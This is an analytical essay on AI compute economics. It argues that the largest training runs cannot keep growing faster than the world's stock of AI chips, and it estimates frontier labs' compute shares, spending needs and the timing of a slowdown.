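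Much of the rest serves customers, whose numbers and use have grown quickly. Developers also need a great deal of compute for research. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and 机器之心 lists experiments, synthetic data (training text that other models write) and reinforcement learning among the uses of compute. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the largest site in December 2025 could complete more than 20 runs of GPT-4's size every month. A developer can use that capacity to test many ideas at a moderate scale instead of training one enormous model.

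Testing ideas is useful if it leads to better training methods, and Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in model capabilities to such algorithmic progress. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's view that a developer might stay among the leaders without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in one run, even with no limits on its internal research. In that case, developing a new model also uses compute for thousands of earlier experiments, which its training total excludes.

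AI assistants make this research compute more valuable. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the rate of software progress is proportional to:

labour⁰·⁵⁵ × research compute⁰·⁴⁵

If AI assistants double the effective amount of labour but compute stays the same, progress is only 1.46 times as fast (2⁰·⁵⁵), because researchers have more ideas than they can test. If research compute doubles too, progress is twice as fast. Developers therefore have a strong reason to buy more chips for experiments when their researchers become more productive. The exponents are assumptions, but this incentive exists whenever a shortage of either labour or compute makes the other less useful.

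What counts as a training run is also becoming less clear. Generating synthetic data can take a lot of compute, as AlphaGo's simulated games did, and a developer may not count that compute as training. Companies sometimes train an existing model further and release the result under a new name. Nesov suspects that Fable 5.2 is Fable 5 with more training, in which case its training compute depends on whether Anthropic includes the compute used for Fable 5.

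Better disclosure could resolve some of this uncertainty. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures for the public to track, including how labs allocate their compute. A developer's total compute is already a better measure of its use of the world's stock than its largest training run is.

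## Why training runs cannot outgrow the stock indefinitely

No training run can use more chips than the world has, so the largest runs can't keep growing faster than the stock of AI compute. If the largest run used 1% of the stock in mid-2025, and runs grow 5× a year while the stock grows 2.5× a year, a single run would need every AI chip in the world by early 2032. Runs would have to slow down years earlier, because AI developers also need chips for research and for serving customers. After that, runs could still grow as fast as the stock.

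### The argument

1. A training run can use at most the whole stock of AI compute.
2. The largest runs grow faster than the stock.
3. The length of a run and its utilisation have upper limits.
4. Therefore the growth of the largest runs must at some point fall to that of the stock.

The compute used in training runs can grow faster than the stock only while the runs' share of the stock, their utilisation or their length is rising. None of these can rise forever, so if the stock's growth rate stays fixed, the growth of training runs must eventually slow to match it. We cannot tell from this argument when that will happen. The two rates would also meet if the stock's growth sped up to match that of the runs.

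### Whether a run could exceed the stock

The first premise is almost true by definition, since the stock includes all AI chips. A run could use hardware outside the stock, such as gaming cards, but most of those are too slow and scattered to help.

A more serious loophole is that developers can continue training an older model. The new model then inherits the older one's computation, and a series of models could in principle accumulate operations for many years. Exponential growth limits how much this can add. If the stock has always grown by a factor *g* a year, the most work that all AI chips could ever have done is:

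total work to date = one year's work by today's stock ÷ ln *g*

For growth of 2.5× a year, ln *g* is 0.92, so a model that inherited every operation AI chips had ever done would contain only about 1.09 years of work by today's stock. This limit grows exactly as fast as the stock, so training compute can't outgrow the stock forever by inheriting old work.

### Longer runs and busier chips

Longer runs have helped training compute outgrow the stock, but a developer with a release date in mind gains less and less from starting earlier. A run that starts *L* years before the release has to begin with the smaller number of chips available then. If the developer's chips grow by a factor *g* a year and the run keeps the same chips throughout, its compute is proportional to:

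*L* ÷ *g*ᴸ

This is largest when *L* is 1 ÷ ln *g*, or 13 months for growth of 2.5× a year. A longer run would do less work than one that started later on more chips. A 13-month run does only 1.9 times as much work as a 100-day run with the same release date. If the developer can add chips during the run, starting earlier always helps a little, but even an endless run would do only 4.5 times as much work as a 100-day run.

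Utilisation can't exceed 100%, and reinforcement learning tends to push it below the 40% assumed for ordinary training. Developers can also get more operations from the same chips by training with numbers stored in fewer bits, but formats are already down to 4 bits.

When the compute used in training runs grows 5× a year and the stock grows 2.5×, the ratio of a run's compute to the stock doubles every year. Anything that doubles the compute a run can get from the same stock therefore postpones the limit by one year.

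| Change to a 100-day run at 40% utilisation | Gain in compute | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 13-month run on a fixed set of chips | 1.9× | 11 months |
| Utilisation of 60% | 1.5× | 7 months |
| 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers | 2× | 12 months |
| All three | 5.6× | 2.5 years |

The third premise therefore holds, and the remaining gains from longer runs and better utilisation are small. To keep growing faster than the stock, training runs would mostly have to use a larger share of the world's chips.

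### Whether runs still outgrow the stock

The second premise was true until at least mid-2025, but it may not be true now. No known run has exceeded Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP since July 2025, while the stock has more than tripled. If no secret run has been larger, training runs have already stopped outgrowing the stock, at least temporarily, even though the largest run used only about 1% of the stock.

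Fast growth could resume, because a lack of chips does not explain the pause. The largest data centers could already support training runs several times the size of Grok 4's.

### When the limit would bind

If a run's share of the stock is *s* and its ceiling is *c*, the time until it reaches the ceiling is:

years = ln(*c* ÷ *s*) ÷ ln(growth of runs ÷ growth of stock)

The table starts from a share of 1% in July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4, and holds run length and utilisation constant.

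| Growth of runs | Growth of stock | 5% of the stock | 20% of the stock | Whole stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 3× | 3.2 years (2028) | 5.9 years (2031) | 9.0 years (2034) |
| 5× | 2.5× | 2.3 years (2027) | 4.3 years (2029) | 6.6 years (2032) |
| 4× | 3× | 5.6 years (2031) | 10.4 years (2035) | 16.0 years (2041) |
| 4× | 2.5× | 3.4 years (2028) | 6.4 years (2031) | 9.8 years (2035) |

The dates depend much more on the gap between the growth rates than on the starting share. Starting from 2% instead of 1% makes the dates in the second row only a year earlier. Lowering the growth of training runs from 5× to 4× makes the last date in that row three years later.

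They also assume that runs have kept growing since Grok 4. If Grok 4 is still the largest run, the largest run would take only about 0.35% of today's stock. If runs started growing 5× a year again today from that size, while the stock grew 2.5× a year, they would reach 20% of the stock in late 2032 and all of it in early 2035.

For a single training run, a ceiling of 20% of the world's AI chips is more realistic than 100%. If five labs of equal size shared all the chips and each put its whole share into one run, each run would get 20%. Even that is generous, because labs use their chips for much more than one run. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI divided its 2025 compute roughly evenly between serving customers and research and development (R&D), and most of its 2024 R&D compute went to experiments instead of final training runs. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*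 (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, and that less than a third of it paid for serving customers.

If a lab used 15% of the world's stock of AI compute and put a third of its chips into one training run, that run's ceiling would be 5% of the stock. With training runs growing 5× a year and the stock growing 2.5×, runs would reach that ceiling before the end of 2027.

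The ceiling for a run at a single site is even lower, at 2% to 3% of the stock for Colossus 2. Epoch AI estimates that the largest site's compute grows not much faster than the stock. A run that used 1% of the stock in mid-2025 and kept growing 5× a year would therefore be too large for any one site by about the end of 2026.

Developers can exceed that limit by connecting sites, as Google and OpenAI have already done. Reinforcement learning makes this easier, since chips that generate answers can work separately and need updated parameters only occasionally. Spreading a run over many sites lets a lab use all of its chips but doesn't add to the world's stock.

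Rising chip prices would probably slow the growth of training runs before any of these ceilings did. Chip rents rose about 30% in early 2026, when no lab used more than about 15% of the running stock. As a buyer's share grows, it has to outbid users who value their chips increasingly highly.

### What it would cost to speed up the stock

The stock could in principle grow as fast as training runs, but the cost would soon become enormous. If computing power per dollar keeps growing about 1.3× a year, additions to the stock can grow 4× a year only if spending grows about 3.1× a year (4 ÷ 1.3).

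Josh You of Epoch AI starts from perhaps $1 trillion of AI capital spending in 2027. The table extends this to 2030, assuming the world economy produces $120 trillion in 2027 and grows 5% a year in dollar terms.

| Growth of additions per year | Growth of spending needed | Spending in 2030 | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 1.9× | $7 trillion | 5% |
| 3× | 2.3× | $12 trillion | 9% |
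| 4× | 3.1× | $29 trillion | 21% |
| 5× | 3.8× | $57 trillion | 41% |

Faster improvement in chips would help, but not enough. If computing power per dollar grew 1.49× a year, the rate for AI chips bought from 2023 to 2025, growth of 5× a year would still require 27% of world output in 2030.

The $1 trillion starting point may also be too low. A one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, so $1 trillion pays for about 26 gigawatts. That is close to the lower forecast of new capacity in 2027 and is probably too little for additions to grow 2.5× that year. The upper forecast, 50 gigawatts, would cost $1.9 trillion. Starting from that amount would nearly double every share in the table.

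You concludes that growth of 4× a year would be feasible only if AI began to accelerate economic growth dramatically. AI revenue has grown fast enough to make that possibility worth considering. You and Bye (2026) estimate in *An update on AI's most important number* that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. If it tripled every year, it would match the size of today's world economy in about six years. They don't consider this a reasonable forecast, and they note that growth may already have slowed during 2026.

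Even if revenue grew 3× a year, it would not pay for a stock that kept up with training runs. The two labs would be earning about $2.8 trillion a year by August 2029, while expanding additions to the stock 4× a year would require $9.5 trillion of spending that year. Other AI companies' revenue and loans could cover part of the difference, but covering the rest would require either much faster revenue growth or lenders willing to wait a very long time for repayment.

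The stock's growth is more likely to slow than to speed up over several years, because even the present rate of 2.5× a year would require spending about 5% of world output by 2030. If the stock's growth slowed to 2× a year while training runs grew 5× a year, runs would go from 1% to 20% of the stock in 3.3 years, instead of 4.3 years at the stock's present growth rate.

### The same limit for whole companies

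The argument also applies to a company's total compute use. The evidence for this version is better, because labs and their suppliers disclose more about power and spending than about individual training runs.

In May 2026, You estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the AI compute running at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic alone used 15% to 20%. As an illustration, You supposed that these two had 20% and grew 4× a year while the world's stock grew 3×. Their share would then rise by a third every year, double in about two and a half years and pass 80% within five:

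20% × (4 ÷ 3)⁵ ≈ 84%

At that point the two labs' compute could hardly grow faster than the stock. If the other leading labs' compute grew as fast as theirs, that point would come sooner.

Epoch AI published more detailed estimates in September. The last column of the table is based on an assumed 16 million H100e running at the end of 2025.

| Lab | Compute used, end of 2025 (H100e) | 90% interval | Share of running stock |
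|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4% |
| All five | 6.1 million | | 38% |

If chips take two quarters to start running instead of one, the five labs' share of the stock rises from 38% to 51%. Either way, their combined compute could grow at most two to three times as much as the stock before they were using all of it. At You's growth rates, their share would go from 38% to 80% in 2.6 years.

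The OpenAI estimate is the most reliable. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) derives it from the company's disclosed power capacity, 1.9 gigawatts, and assumes that OpenAI's new chips each year match Nvidia's sales. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion in 2025 gives almost the same result, 1.64 million H100e. Anthropic's figure is less reliable because it comes from a memo in which OpenAI, its main competitor, told investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts. The estimates for DeepMind and Meta depend on how their parent companies divide chips between the labs and other work, which neither company fully discloses.

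According to the same documentation, OpenAI had about 0.39 million H100e at the end of 2024 and Anthropic had 0.21 million. Together they used about 12% of the 5 million H100e then running, and their share rose to 18% a year later, a faster rise than in You's illustration. But Anthropic's 2024 figure is estimated from its spending and its 2025 figure from its power, so its measured growth of 5.7× partly reflects the change in method. Its spending on compute grew only 2.7× between the two years.

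### What the labs' spending in 2026 shows

Spending data from autumn 2026 suggest that Anthropic's and OpenAI's compute is still growing faster than the stock, though perhaps not by much. According to You's estimates, Anthropic's compute spending grows 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×, while the stock recently grew 2.6× in a year. The labs' compute probably grew somewhat more slowly than their spending, because rents per unit of computing power rose in early 2026.

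A rough estimate of Anthropic's share shows how uncertain this is. The company spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, enough to rent about 1.9 million H100e for the whole quarter at $2.35 an hour each, the market price for H100s that spring. That is 7% of the roughly 29 million H100e then running, the same share as at the end of 2025.

Anthropic probably pays less than the market price for compute, since it signs long contracts and uses many of Amazon's and Google's cheaper chips. At the start of 2026 it spent about $3 billion a quarter and had about 1.2 million H100e, which implies a price of about $1.17 an hour. At that price, $10 billion would rent 3.9 million H100e, or 13% of the running stock. The true figure is probably between this and the figure at the market price, because some of Anthropic's newer capacity is expensive. It agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for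 part of xAI's Colossus 2 and for Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100e.

Forecasts of power capacity imply a larger increase. You cites outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. If all the new capacity held Nvidia's GB200s, the two would together have 11 to 13.5 million H100e, or 26% to 31% of the running stock. The spending data suggest that Anthropic, at least, may fall short of the forecast.

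The next table starts from the two labs' 18% share at the end of 2025 and assumes that the stock keeps growing 2.6× a year.

| Growth of the two labs' compute | Time for their share to double | Time to reach 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 4× | 1.6 years | 3.5 years (mid-2029) |
| 3.5× | 2.3 years | 5.0 years (end of 2030) |
| 3× | 4.8 years | 10.4 years (2036) |

The middle row gives almost the same date as You's illustration, because the stock and the labs both grow more slowly, and the two effects offset each other. But the range is wide. Growth of 3× is plausible if OpenAI's spending trend is the better guide, and would give the two labs room to grow until the mid-2030s.

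### The labs' own plans

The labs' published plans already include a slowdown. OpenAI told investors in April 2026 that it plans to have 30 gigawatts by 2030, according to 龙 in *IPO前的军备竞赛！Anthropic11个月内锁定5170亿美元算力，但仍落后OpenAI*. To get there from 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, its capacity would have to grow 1.74× a year through the end of 2030. If each watt also supports 40% more computing power every year, OpenAI's compute would grow about 2.4× a year, slightly slower than the world's stock grows now.

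Most of that growth would come early. OpenAI's internal forecasts put its capacity in the low double digits of gigawatts in 2027. If it had 12 gigawatts at the end of that year, it would need to grow only 1.36× a year in power, or about 1.9× in compute, to reach its target. *Trends in economic inputs to AI* also finds that the company's financial projections for 2025 to 2030 show much slower growth than in the past.

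Anthropic signed agreements for at least 14.8 gigawatts in the 11 months to September 2026, in addition to the 1 to 2 gigawatts it already had. OpenAI plans 30 gigawatts, which brings the two labs' total to about 46. The world's AI chips will need about 50 gigawatts at the end of 2026, and forecasts of new capacity in 2027 range from 25 to 50 gigawatts. If the world added that much every year from 2027 to 2030, it would have 150 to 250 gigawatts by the end of 2030, and the two labs would use 18% to 31% of it, well under half.

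Plans can change quickly, though. In December 2025 Anthropic told investors that it would spend $180 billion on rented servers through 2029. By September 2026 its announced deals were worth up to $517 billion over about ten years, and Downing reports $800 billion in chip contracts in Anthropic's October filing. These totals cover different periods and kinds of spending, but they show that a plan from early 2026 is a poor guide to the upper limit. Not all the contracts are firm, since either side can cancel the Colossus deal with 90 days' notice.

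The remaining chips also have other users, who would have to give them up or go without new ones. Many serve smaller AI developers, open-weight models, or fields such as biology and robotics. Meta uses a large number to choose posts and advertisements, and credits AI recommendations with much of a 30% rise in the time people spend on Instagram videos. Companies with such profitable uses would not sell their capacity cheaply. Long-term cloud contracts commit much of the rest to particular customers, although Anthropic's rental of Colossus 1 shows that a lab can take over a rival's chips if it pays enough.

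### What a slowdown would mean for AI progress

If training runs grew only as fast as the stock, each tenfold increase would take longer:

| Growth of training compute | Time for a tenfold increase |
|---|---|
| 5× a year | 1.4 years |
| 2.5× a year | 2.5 years |
| 1.9× a year | 3.6 years |
| 1.6× a year | 4.9 years |

The last two rows show what could happen if AI chips came to dominate chip production and the stock could grow only as fast as the chip industry. Progress that depends on larger runs would then take two and a half to three and a half times as long as it did at 5×.

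You argues that even a sharp slowdown in the growth of the labs' compute would not be a "wall". The stock would keep growing for years even if spending stayed flat, chips would keep improving, and labs could keep training new models on the chips they had. The limit applies to how fast training compute grows and sets no maximum for what a model can do.

Better algorithms could make up for part of the slowdown, and the faster they improve, the less the slowdown matters. Suppose improved training methods cut the compute needed for a given result by two-thirds every year. Runs that grow 5× a year then have the same effect as runs growing 15× a year with fixed methods, and runs that grow 2.5× have the same effect as runs growing 7.5×. A hundredfold gain in effective compute takes 1.7 years at the faster growth rate and 2.3 years at the slower one, compared with 2.9 and 5.0 years with fixed methods.

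This objection doesn't contradict the argument, which is about the number of operations, not the quality of the model. But it does weaken the inference that slower growth in compute means slower progress in AI. Some of Anthropic's 2026 models advanced the state of the art with a fraction of Grok 4's training compute, which is evidence for the objection.

But algorithmic progress also depends on the stock, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. In Greenblatt's model, if labour stays the same, research compute that grows 4× a year speeds up software progress by 1.87× a year, compared with 1.51× if compute grows 2.5× a year. AI assistants could offset the difference by doing more of the research, but they run on the same chips.

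A lab whose total compute grew no faster than the stock would therefore find it harder to divide that compute among training, experiments and serving customers, whose demand for tokens is growing much faster than the stock. It could protect its largest training runs by serving fewer customers, but it would lose revenue that pays for more chips. It could instead serve more customers and let its training runs grow more slowly than the stock.
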